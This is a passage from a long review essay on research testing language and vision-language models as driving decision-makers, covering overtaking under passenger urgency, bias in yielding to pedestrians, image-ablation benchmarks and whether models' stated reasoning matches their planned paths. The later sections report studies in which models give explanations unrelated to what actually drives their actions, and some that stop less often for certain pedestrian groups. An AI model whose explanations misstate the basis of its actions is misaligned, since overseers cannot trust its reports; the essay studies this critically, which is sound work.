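| Options | overtake or follow | overtake, close the gap or follow |
| Images | the same in every case | none |

The results may not conflict, because they could describe different models. *CARE-Drive* tested an OpenAI model, but GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the other study, chose the cautious option behind a cyclist so often that its choices there are little evidence of how urgency affects it. When GPT-4o did force its way onto the motorway, its explanations mentioned urgency about as often as safety. This hints that it can treat a hurry as a reason to press on, though a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused its decision.

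The medical emergency, which *CARE-Drive* never mentioned, could also account for the difference. Bao and colleagues entered urgency in the equation as a single number (0, 1 or 2), which assumes that going from no urgency to being late has the same effect as going from being late to an emergency. If lateness had no effect, or made the models slightly more cautious, a strong enough response to the emergency would still make the coefficient negative. The prediction for a passenger who is late for work, in the table for the cyclist scene, depends on this assumption of equal effects, which may be wrong.

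The road situations also differed. In *CARE-Drive*, overtaking meant breaking the law in front of an oncoming car, and a passenger's hurry may have made that look reckless. Bao and colleagues varied neither the legality of the manoeuvre nor the oncoming traffic, so their models had less to weigh against urgency. Their models could also respond to urgency by closing the gap, an intermediate option that *CARE-Drive* didn't offer.

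How the prompt presents the passenger's hurry may also matter. In *Drive As You Like* (2025), a language model reads a passenger's instruction and chooses a driving style for the car. Given "I am running late for work", it chose the aggressive style. That model had to work out what the passenger wanted, whereas in *CARE-Drive* the hurry was one fact about the situation, and the model had to decide what the car should do.

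The easiest next step would be to use the public data to compare DeepSeek-V3's choices for passengers who were late for work with its choices for passengers who were in no hurry. If lateness alone made the model less cautious, the medical emergency can't be the whole explanation.

A new experiment could then settle most of the rest by giving gpt-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 the same cyclist scene in words only. It would test every combination of the three levels of urgency and four other variables: whether there is an oncoming car, whether the line is solid or dashed, whether the reason list is included, and whether the model has two options or three. Running each of the 96 conditions 30 times would take 2,880 runs, fewer than in the second stage of *CARE-Drive*. For example, if the effect of a hurry reversed whenever the line became dashed, the law would be the likely explanation. If the effect differed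 between the models in every condition, the likely explanation would be the model itself. The researchers would need to choose the gap to the oncoming car carefully, because if a model never overtakes, the experiment can't show whether a hurry makes it more cautious.

### Who the other road user is

In the pedestrian scene, the person near the crossing could be a child, a student, an elderly person, a police officer or a pregnant woman. They could be looking around, talking or watching a phone, and they could be 10, 50 or 100 metres away. Regardless of these details, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 always chose the neutral option, which was to slow down but keep moving and see what the pedestrian does.

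DeepSeek-V3 chose the neutral option in 1,428 of its 1,500 answers (95%), the conservative option in 55 and the aggressive option in 17. The method section implies about 500 cases per model, so perhaps each model answered every case in this scene. The discrepancy does not affect the percentage. The results were broadly similar when Bao and colleagues let the models answer in their own words, so the wording of the options probably does not explain the pattern.

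Bao and colleagues interpret this as a shared concern for pedestrian safety. That is generous, because the models hardly ever chose the safest option, which was to slow right down or stop and let the person cross. It is also a fault that the models were not sensitive to distance. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so an answer that makes sense for a pedestrian 100 metres away is unlikely to make sense at 10 metres.

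Earlier studies examined pedestrians' identities in a much more extreme setting, where an automated car can't save everyone. The Moral Machine, an online experiment run by researchers at MIT, asked people whom the car should save. Takemoto (2024) put such dilemmas to language models. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the models' choices partly matched human preferences, but that some models tended to save fewer people over more, or older people over younger ones.

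Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025) created 13,122 versions of a brake failure in *Where is morality on wheels?* by varying the size, age, gender and risk of death of two groups, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Age, gender and the expected number of deaths all significantly affected GPT-4's choices. But brakes rarely fail, and a car would seldom have so much information about the people in front of it, whereas drivers decide every day whether to stop for a pedestrian.

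Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested whether language models show biases similar to human drivers' when deciding whether to yield to pedestrians. They cite American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than White pedestrians for drivers to stop. For their test, they took 3,157 written descriptions of real road scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They removed any mention of gender, then added a description of the person, such as their ethnicity, religion, age or disability, and left everything else unchanged.

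Several of these cues, such as a pedestrian's religion or skin colour, should have no effect on whether the car stops. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random variation can't explain a difference between two versions of a scene.

Qwen-3, a small model with 8 billion parameters, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the description gave no gender but for only 61% when it said the pedestrian was female. Adding any description at all could explain part of that drop, but Qwen-3 also stopped significantly less often for women than for men, even though both descriptions stated a gender. Two other small models, Mistral and the small version of Llama 3.1, stopped almost every time for most groups.

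All four models stopped less often for pedestrians described as paralysed. Qwen-3 stopped for them in only 10% of cases, and Llama 3.1 in 95%, compared with at least 99.6% for every other disability description. Yoldas and colleagues treat this as bias. The models may instead have inferred that a paralysed person couldn't be about to walk into the road. That mistake would be just as dangerous, because the scene described someone about to cross.

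For GPT-4o, the differences were tiny. It stopped around half a percentage point less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones, or in about 16 fewer scenes out of 3,157. With so many groups to compare, a few differences this small could reach statistical significance by chance.

GPT-4o stopped nearly every time here, but it never chose to yield fully when given Bao and colleagues' three options. Although the scenes differed, the contrast is a good reason to suspect that the available answers affect how cautious a model appears.

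Testing VLMs for the same bias is harder, because researchers rarely have two photographs that differ only in who is crossing. Yoldas and colleagues used ordinary photographs and had each model guess the pedestrian's characteristics, then separately decide whether to stop. They kept only pictures where the model had already said that the pedestrian intended to cross and the car needed to stop. Even then, the typical stopping rate was 30% for the best of the four models and 1% for the worst, LLaVA-NeXT. The models contradicted themselves so often that their failure to stop is a bigger problem than any difference between groups.

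In the photograph test, Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the pedestrians it classed as fair-skinned and none of those it classed as very dark-skinned. Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35% of those it classed as women and 28% of those it classed as men. Unlike the text test, this one can't show that appearance caused the differences, because the pictures may also have differed in lighting, distance or type of street. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that it is the less robust of their two tests. They had to leave out GPT-4o because it refused to guess the characteristics of people in photographs.

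One proposal is to remove demographic details from a scene description before a model makes its decision. Developers may need to do this deliberately, since the VLM that wrote the original descriptions mentioned gender 258 times without being asked. A filter would prevent a model from using a pedestrian's religion or skin colour. But if it also removed age, the model wouldn't know when a cyclist ahead was a child, which is a good reason to hang back.

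## Experiments that change the picture

To find out whether a VLM uses the camera picture, researchers have to change the picture and keep the words the same, because experiments with a fixed picture, or with none, can't show this. They can remove the picture, damage it, or hide or add objects in it.

### Answering without the image

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) replaced the camera images with black ones. They tested 12 VLMs on their benchmark, DriveBench, in 17 settings: normal images, 15 kinds of damaged image, and text alone. DriveBench has 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions. Its core is 1,261 questions about 200 moments of driving, and most of the others repeat these with damaged images.

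The questions come from an earlier set called DriveLM. In its multiple-choice questions about what the automated car will do next, the correct answer is "going straight" about 78.6% of the time. A model that always gives this answer, without looking at the scene, outscores one that examines every scene and answers 75% correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore chose a more even mix of answers for their own benchmark.

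The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that people and seven of the models answered correctly. The perception questions ask what another road user is doing and have three options, so guessing gives about 33%. The behaviour questions ask how the automated car will steer and how fast it will go. They have four options, so guessing gives 25%.

| | Perception, with image | Perception, black image | Behaviour, with image | Behaviour, black image |
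|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | not tested | 69.5 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |

On the perception questions, GPT-4o did as well with a black image as with a real one. It could beat guessing because the questions give each object's camera and position in the frame, and vehicles in some positions are usually doing the same thing.

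Equal scores don't prove that GPT-4o ignored the picture, because it may have answered different questions correctly in the two settings. Counting how many individual answers changed when the image went black would be a better measure. With only 200 questions of each kind, differences of two or three points could also be chance.

Three models did much worse on perception without the image, and two of them fell below the guessing rate. They may have refused to answer some questions, which would be the right response to a black image. If so, the scoring favours models that guess.

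The behaviour scores are less useful for judging whether the models use images. GPT-4o scored barely above the guessing rate with the picture, so its score had almost no room to drop when the picture was removed. The scores do show the gap between the models and people, who chose correctly 69.5% of the time.

For open questions, such as which actions would be safe, Xie and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, grade the answers out of 100. GPT-4o's planning answers scored 75.8 with the real images and 73.2 with black images in their place. Advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any road, so a grader can give it a high mark even if the model has seen nothing. In the cyclist scene, a recommendation to stay behind at a safe distance could be the same kind of generic advice.

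These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The black-image test is still useful because it needs no new photographs and shows how much of its score a model can get from the words alone.

### Damaged images and words about damage

The damaged images simulated problems such as fog, snow, darkness, water on the lens, failed cameras and transmission errors. People's average score on the behaviour questions fell from 69.5 to 54.1 on these images. GPT-4o's score, which here includes marks for its explanations, fell only from 45.4 to 44.3.

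GPT-4o did no worse on the same questions with a black image, scoring 50.0. Its results in fog therefore don't show that it can see through fog, or that it has an advantage over people in bad weather.

Mentioning the damage in the question often had a larger effect than the damage itself. When the question referred to the snow in a snowy image, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points and GPT-4o's by about 8. Some models began to reply that they couldn't judge a road user's movement from such an image, though they had answered for the same image when the question didn't mention the damage.

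Xie and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise damage but usually don't mention it unless prompted. That is a problem in a car, where the VLM would need to warn the rest of the system when it can't see. It also complicates experiments with text cues, because telling the model that visibility is poor may make it more cautious whatever the picture shows.

### Adding facts to the picture

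*DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models correct facts about the scene in words. Its benchmark contains 16,185 questions about 2,610 situations recorded by drivers of Li Auto cars in 148 Chinese cities. The correct action is the one the driver took, after manual checks to remove mistakes and illegal manoeuvres.

Each action question came with up to two sets of earlier questions and their answers. The vision set covers what is in the scene, such as a traffic sign. The language set covers what it means for the car, such as whether the sign applies to its lane. The average accuracy of the 12 models was:

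| Answers supplied to the model | Average accuracy on actions |
|---|---|
| Vision and language | 90.7% |
| Language only | 87.4% |
| Vision only | 86.6% |
| Neither | 82.7% |

*DriveAction* reports a 3.3-point drop from the first row to the second, when the written answers to the vision questions are removed. The abstract calls this removing "vision input", which is easy to misread as removing the pictures, but the three camera frames in the basic prompt seem to have stayed. The 82.7% in the last row therefore isn't a score for driving without images.

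The comparison shows that the models missed or failed to use some of what was in the pictures. If they had already extracted every relevant fact and worked out what it meant, the extra text would not have helped. The eight-point gain is unlikely to be chance, because repeated runs of two of the models varied by only a few tenths of a point. A model that gets such facts from other software could choose better than one that relies on the camera alone.

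The models were weakest on the decisions closest to overtaking. They chose the driver's action in 54.8% to 71.1% of lane changes made to save time, which include passing slow vehicles and avoiding stationary ones, compared with 97.8% to 99.5% of cases involving moving obstacles. Hao and colleagues suggest that the models prioritize avoiding collisions over making progress. Some of these errors could also be reasonable disagreements, since one careful driver may pass a slow vehicle where another waits.

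*DriveAction* can't test the dilemma in the cyclist scene, because it excludes illegal manoeuvres such as crossing a solid line. It does include legal manoeuvres for passing cyclists and pedestrians.

Its separate scores for vision questions and actions also allow a rough check of whether better perception goes with better decisions. On traffic lights, GPT-4o mini answered 58.0% of the vision questions correctly and chose the right action in 88.0% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered more of the vision questions correctly (65.1%) but chose the right action in only 57.3% of cases. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.07 for traffic lights and about 0.19 for lane changes made to save time, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

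Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and comparing models can't show whether a particular model's decisions depend on what it detects. But the model that was best at recognizing traffic lights did not make the best decisions at them.

### "What if" reasoning in accident videos

Some developers hope to teach driving models what causes accidents by training them to ask "what if" questions before they decide. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) tested this idea on five small open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

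Two versions of each model were trained on dashcam videos, some showing normal driving and others an accident or the moments before one. Both versions learned to detect whether there was an accident, describe the scene and choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping the same speed. One version also learned to write a "what if" question and answer before choosing. For example, the question might be what would have happened if a pedestrian had obeyed the signal, and the answer might be that there would have been no collision.

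The stop measure is the percentage of videos labelled "stop" for which the model answers "stop" on a single try. The keep measure is the same for videos labelled "keep". The results were:

| Model | Stop, without "what if" | Stop, with "what if" | Keep, without "what if" | Keep, with "what if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4 | 26.2 | 78.0 | 67.2 |
| InternVL2-2B | 17.3 | 26.5 | 83.2 | 78.8 |
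| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1 | 27.8 | 74.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7 | 45.7 | 59.3 | 45.1 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9 | 30.0 | 69.7 | 53.8 |

All five models recognised more of the situations that called for a stop, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B more than doubled its score. But all five did worse when the car should have kept going. A quarter of the test videos called for stopping, a quarter for slowing down and half for keeping the same speed. With these proportions, Qwen's overall accuracy fell from about 44.6% to 43.2%.

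The other models' overall accuracy either rose by one or two points or fell by four or five. None of the ten versions was right more than about 53% of the time, while a model that always kept its speed would score 50%. "What if" reasoning mostly made the models more likely to stop, without making them much better at recognizing when they should. That could still be worthwhile, because failing to stop is usually more dangerous than stopping unnecessarily, although needless stops can cause rear-end collisions.

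In a separate test on normal driving videos, Qwen wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 69% of cases with "what if" reasoning and 25% without it. Adding hazard-related text to the input raised the error rate with "what if" reasoning from 69% to 72%, while adding text unrelated to safety raised it to 79%. If the model had been reacting to the meaning of the words, the hazard text should have had the larger effect.

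Oh and Lee then continued training two of the models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The shift towards stopping remained. It also remained in Qwen when they removed the reward's penalty for missed stops, so the penalty can't have caused the shift.

The labels are a weaker part of the study. A larger VLM wrote them, and its instructions allowed it to use the "what if" text when choosing the correct action. A model that writes similar text before choosing an action may match the labels better simply because it imitates the larger model's method.

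People who checked 100 of these annotated videos found 86 usable. Oh and Lee report that the same trends appeared in those 86, but the scores are consistent with only nine of them being labelled "stop". On those nine, four models improved, while InternVL2-1B fell from three correct answers to two.

### Driving straight ahead

Oh and Lee also looked at planned paths in ordinary traffic, using an existing dataset with "what if" questions. Of the 5,119 paths planned by a model trained without such questions, 6.58% moved at least half a metre to the side, compared with 1.93% for a model trained with them. In scenes where the recorded driver had moved sideways at least that far, 18.85% of the first model's paths did so and 5.55% of the second's.

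Passing a cyclist requires moving sideways, so this kind of training could make a car less likely to overtake even when the lane is clear. The usual path error may not reflect this problem, because most recorded drivers in the dataset drove fairly straight, and a model that almost always does the same can have a low average error. Oh and Lee suggest this may explain some of the improvements other researchers attributed to better reasoning.

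*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no correlation between driving models' accuracy on questions about cause and effect and their accuracy in predicting paths. A model can learn to answer questions about accidents better without planning better.

### Hiding the cause of an accident

In their most direct test, Oh and Lee hid part of the picture just before a collision. One mask covered the object that would cause the accident, another covered an irrelevant object, and a third covered part of the background. The researchers counted how often the decision differed from the one for the original video.

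When people took the test, they changed their decisions most often after the cause disappeared and much less often in the other two conditions. Most of the models made little distinction. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed:

| Model and training | Cause hidden | Irrelevant object hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B, without "what if" | 40.8 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
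| InternVL2-2B, with "what if" | 45.1 | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, without "what if" | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with "what if" | 52.4 | 54.6 | 51.9 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B, without "what if" | 43.4 | 39.6 | 41.4 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B, with "what if" | 50.8 | 51.9 | 51.3 |

InternVL2-2B was about four percentage points more sensitive to the cause, and "what if" training didn't widen the gap much. Qwen changed its decision about equally often whatever the mask covered.

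The high rates in every column are odd, because hiding a patch of background shouldn't change almost half of a model's driving decisions. The masks themselves may have changed the decisions, since a covered patch looks unlike anything on a normal road.

Random variation is another possible explanation. If a model ignored the video and randomly chose "stop" 20% of the time, "slow down" 25% and "keep" 55%, two of its answers to the same video would differ about 60% of the time. Showing each video twice without a mask would reveal how much of the change came from the masks.

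The measure also counts changes in either direction. Removing a hazard should make a model less likely to stop, so only a switch from "stop" to "keep" makes sense. A model that never reacted to the hazard has no reason to change its decision when the hazard disappears. Without "what if" reasoning, these models missed about four in five of the videos that called for a stop, so in many cases they may not have reacted to the hazard in the first place.

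Oh and Lee also estimated which parts of the image influenced the models' words, and measured how much those parts overlapped with the object that caused the accident. They calculated the overlap as the area the two shared divided by the total area the two covered. For Qwen's decisions, it was 19.75% without "what if" training and 19.86% with it. The reasoning changed Qwen's choices without making it rely more on the hazard in the picture.

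This combination is good evidence that these models hadn't learned to pick out causes, though they are far smaller than the commercial models in the overtaking experiments. Oh and Lee say their conclusions may not extend to closed or specialised driving models.

### Hazards painted into real scenes

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to add hazards to images of 66 real driving scenes from Germany. The hazards included fires, vehicles driving against the traffic and falling cyclists. The researchers intended each one to be physically plausible and serious enough to require the driving model to change both its explanation and its path.

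The researchers compared four vision-language-action (VLA) models. Three were versions of their own planner, each trained with a different reward. The first was rewarded for explanations that fitted both the scene and the planned path, the second for explanations that matched an expert's, and the third for paths close to the recorded driver's. The fourth was Alpamayo-1.5-10B, an openly available driving model.

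No driver had faced the invented hazards, so there was no recorded path for comparison. Gemini judged whether the explanation and the path each responded appropriately, and whether the model changed its path because it had recognised the hazard. The results for all the hazards together were:

| Model | Explanation responded | Path responded | Path responded because of the recognised hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
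| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| Rewarded for matching recorded paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Rewarded for matching expert explanations | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Rewarded for consistent explanations | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |

In one scene with an added cyclist, the model trained to match recorded paths wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. The model trained for consistency wrote that it would slow down and planned a path that did. This example illustrates what the last column measures, not how often the models respond to cyclists in particular.

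Foutter and colleagues describe the best model's 7.6% as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo's 4.5%. With 66 scenes, that is a difference of five scenes to three, which could easily be chance. The best model's advantage over Alpamayo in the path column, 31.8% to 15.4%, is stronger evidence of improvement.

Three of the four models changed their path more often than their explanation mentioned the hazard. The best model changed its path in 21 scenes and mentioned the hazard in 12. If the two were unrelated, both would happen in about four scenes, close to the five that Gemini accepted. The results are therefore weak evidence that even this model brakes for the reasons it gives.

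The comparison is harder to trust because Gemini added the hazards to the scenes, judged the responses, and provided the earlier judgments used to train the critic that rewarded the best model. That model may have learned to produce answers that Gemini rates highly. In a separate check, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on about 87% to 95% of judgments about whether parts of a model's reasoning were consistent. Judging a response to a burning road is a different task, so ideally people would also score the responses to these 66 scenes, without knowing which model produced each one.

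The edited images may also have put the models at a disadvantage. None of the models had seen AI-generated pictures in training, and a painted-in cyclist may have odd edges or lighting that a real one wouldn't. Foutter and colleagues treat the results as a rough indication of how the models reason in unfamiliar conditions, not as a measure of driving ability. A useful control would be to paint in something harmless, such as a cyclist on a separate path, to distinguish models that brake for any edit from those that brake for danger.

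### Distance, speed and time-to-collision

To overtake safely using only a camera, a VLM would have to estimate when an oncoming car will arrive. One still image can't provide this, because a parked car and an approaching car at the same distance can look identical. Two images can, because an approaching car grows larger in the frame. If its width is w₁ in the first image and w₂ in the second, taken Δt seconds later, then at a constant closing speed the TTC at the second image is:

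TTC = Δt × w₁ / (w₂ − w₁)

This formula doesn't require the car's distance or speed. Suppose an oncoming car 1.8 metres wide is 125 metres away and the two cars are closing at 25 metres per second. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the oncoming car appears 14.4 pixels wide. Half a second later it is 112.5 metres away and appears 16 pixels wide, so the TTC is 0.5 × 14.4 / 1.6 = 4.5 seconds.

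A small error in the second width makes a large difference:

| Measured width in the second image | Estimated TTC |
|---|---|
| 15 pixels | 12 seconds |
| 16 pixels (correct) | 4.5 seconds |
| 17 pixels | 2.8 seconds |

An error of one pixel could make a dangerous gap look comfortable. Watching for longer helps, because the car appears to grow more between the first image and the last, but the gap gets smaller in the meantime. A model that shrinks its images before processing them has even fewer pixels to work with.

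The experiments in this section don't directly measure how well models perceive movement over time. Xie and colleagues removed questions that depended heavily on seeing such movement. Hao and colleagues supplied three consecutive frames but also gave the vehicles' speeds as numbers, arguing that images alone can't provide them. Oh and Lee gave their models eight frames from each video but only asked them to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping the same speed.

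When Xie and colleagues added artificial motion blur to images, GPT-4o tended to describe the automated car as driving fast. Blur is reasonable evidence of speed, but a long exposure or a shaking camera can cause it too. A model that relied on blur might therefore estimate a higher speed at night, when exposures are longer, than in daylight.

Researchers could test this directly by showing a VLM short simulated clips of an oncoming car, with no speeds or distances in the prompt. They would ask for the TTC in some runs and whether to overtake in others. If the estimates were accurate but the decisions didn't change with the gap, the model would be failing to use the information in the clips. If the estimates were wrong, even a sensible rule for overtaking would produce unsafe decisions. Varying distance and arrival time separately, as Mohammad and colleagues did with human drivers, would also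 show whether the model wrongly treats a distant car as one that will take a long time to arrive.

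## Experiments that change the model's stated reasoning

When a driving model writes that it is slowing down for a cyclist, the explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person looking at the scene and faithful if it reflects what produced the decision, so it can be plausible without being faithful. Foutter and colleagues also distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the decision. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, for instance if writing extra text helps the model regardless of what it says.

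The worry about unfaithful explanations goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025), Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

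Turpin's team changed something that influenced the model's answer and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Researchers can also rewrite the explanation and check whether the decision changes to match.

### Rewriting the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four VLA models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. Each model writes some reasoning and then plans a path. The researchers edited the text and had the model plan again, with the same images and the same record of the car's recent motion. They made five kinds of edit:

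- **Rewrite:** another language model changed the decision, for example from nudging right around a truck to nudging left.
- **Negate:** a fixed template reversed the decision, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to carrying on because the path was clear.
- **Swap:** a decision from another scene replaced the original one.
- **Delete:** the researchers removed the text.
- **Filler:** meaningless characters of the same length replaced the text.

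A model might shift its path slightly after any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the movement this caused:

effect of an edit = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average distance between matching points on the new path and the path the model planned from its own unedited text.

As an invented example, suppose a path has three points. A paraphrase moves them by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres, an average of 0.2. Rewriting the decision moves them by 0.3, 0.7 and 1.4 metres, an average of 0.8. Subtracting the paraphrase average gives the effect of the rewrite, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 metres. If blanking the camera images moves the path by 3 metres on average, the rewrite has 20% of that effect.

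Manalu and colleagues used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 recorded driving events from PhysicalAI-AV, a dataset published by Nvidia. Dividing their average path changes by the change from blanking the cameras gives these percentages:

| Model and dataset | Rewrite | Negate | Swap | Delete | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8% | 1% | 1% | 19% | 17% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10% | 1% | 4% | 26% | 17% |
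| ORION, DriveLM | −1% | 4% | 1% | 7% | 8% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 15% | 3% | 2% | 7% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19% | 18% | 14% | 0% | 3% |

Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to the meaning of the text. AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing the text than to a different decision in it. ORION's −1% means rewriting the decision moved its path slightly less than paraphrasing did. Rewriting the decision had 8% to 10% of the camera effect in AutoVLA, so the model didn't completely ignore the content, but negating the decision had little effect.

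Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving. How weak the connection looks depends on what the effect of changing the reasoning is compared with. Blanking the cameras removes the road, the signs and every other vehicle at once, so few changes to a single sentence could have as large an effect. For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which would be a large change if the movement were all sideways.

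A better comparison would be with how far the path should move if the car obeyed the new text. After three seconds, a car that brakes firmly from 50 km/h is more than 20 metres behind one that keeps its speed. An average shift of 2.1 metres is therefore small for any edit that turns "stop" into "keep going". The measure also doesn't record direction, so it can't show whether a path moved the way the new text required.

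Ignoring some of these edits is also safer. If the images show a pedestrian but the edited text says the path is clear, a car that followed the text could hit the pedestrian. Designers face a trade-off, because when an explanation controls the car, its mistakes also affect the steering.

### Removing the object the model named

In a second test, Manalu and colleagues erased an object that the model's original reasoning had named, such as a stopped truck, from the images, along with its shadow and reflections. They then let the model write new reasoning and plan a new path. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. They left out ORION because most DriveLM scenes had no single removable object that a model would name as its reason.

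The researchers chose an editing method by asking five people to rate three candidates for realism and for how cleanly they removed the object. The highest-rated method averaged 4.61 out of 5. The researchers also discarded images that still showed traces of the removed object, such as the red glow of a car's lights.

After the edit, none of the explanations treated the missing object as still present, but the planned path didn't always match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck gone, the explanation changed to nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same.

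Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches occurred. They also didn't remove irrelevant objects, a control that Oh and Lee included when they masked parts of accident videos. The test is good evidence that the explanations depend on the images, but weaker evidence that the named objects caused the paths.

The researchers then checked whether the models' unedited explanations matched their own paths. They took the scenes in which a model stated that it would move left or right, and looked at which side the path ended on:

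| Model and dataset | Path matched the stated direction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

Random guessing would match about half the time, so the Alpamayo models' words gave almost no information about which side the path would end on. The way the path was measured may partly explain this. In the published examples, Alpamayo-1.5 describes small nudges within a lane. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left and still finish to the right of where it was first pointing. Measuring the path from the centre of the lane would avoid this problem.

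AutoVLA's stated reasoning usually matched its path, but changing the decision stated there had little effect on the path. The reasoning and the path may have come from the same source, such as the driving instruction in AutoVLA's input. An instruction to turn left could produce both the stated decision to turn left and the turn itself.

Foutter and colleagues make a related argument in formal terms. A path that depends on the model's reasoning must agree with it, but agreement doesn't prove this kind of faithfulness, because a model can also produce matching text while computing the path some other way.

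### Active, dormant and distracting objects

An explanation is little use if the model can't tell which objects matter. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested this with 7,285 questions about recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. They gave each visible object one of three labels:

- **Active:** removing the object during the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or direction.
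- **Dormant:** the object has no effect now, but a single physically possible change within half a second could give it one. A pedestrian waiting at a crossing might step into the road, for example.
- **Distractor:** the object is visible but neither active nor dormant, such as a car parked out of the way.

When the car is behind a cyclist, the bicycle is active if the car would go faster without it. The questions include which objects are distractors and whether the car would still have driven on if a green light had been red.

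Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and people reviewed them. The reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 usable drafts, most often by changing an object's label. A later check of 365 finished questions found only three errors.

Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose VLM, did best of the 13 models, answering 70.6% of the questions correctly. The best driving model, ImpromptuVLA-7B, scored 69.3%. Random guessing would score 45.8%, because most questions have two options and the rest have four. Four driving models scored below that: WiseAD, Alpamayo-1.5, SimLingo and OmniDrive.

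A model can score below chance without reasoning backwards, because Chembu and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their software couldn't read it. ORION scored 0% on the multiple-choice questions, which the researchers blame on its answer format. Some of the low scores may therefore partly reflect how well a model follows formatting instructions, which matters less in a car.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and error in the planned path was about −0.1. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres on average, but ranked seventh on the questions.

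With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. As with *DriveAction*, comparing models also can't show how any one of them decides.

### Freezing and over-reacting

Chembu and colleagues also described a change to the scene in words and asked the models to plan a path for the changed scene. They compared each answer with a reference path, which they had generated with a language model and checked for collisions.

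Many models planned almost the same path as before. ORION did so in 98.7% of cases, RecogDrive in 89.0% and SimLingo in 80.4%. The images still showed the original scene, so a model that relied more on the images than on the text would also keep nearly the same path.

The researchers conclude that other models over-reacted, based on the ratio of each model's error after the change to its error in the original scene. For UniDrive-VLA, the error rose from 0.68 to 2.90 metres when the question was about what would happen next, a ratio of about 4.3.

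A high ratio can mean that the model over-reacted or that it didn't react at all. Suppose the correct path for a red light is on average 3 metres from the correct path for a green one. A model that plans the green-light path to within 0.7 metres, then keeps that path when the light changes to red, will have an error of roughly 3 metres and a ratio above 4. RecogDrive has a ratio of 3.6 even though it left 89% of its paths unchanged. To detect over-reaction, the researchers would need to compare how far the model's path moved with how far it should have moved.

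WiseAD adapted best, changing its path meaningfully in the right direction in 48.7% of cases, more than twice the rate of the next model. But it performed poorly in the original scenes, with an error of 2.91 metres.

### Is the reasoning a by-product?

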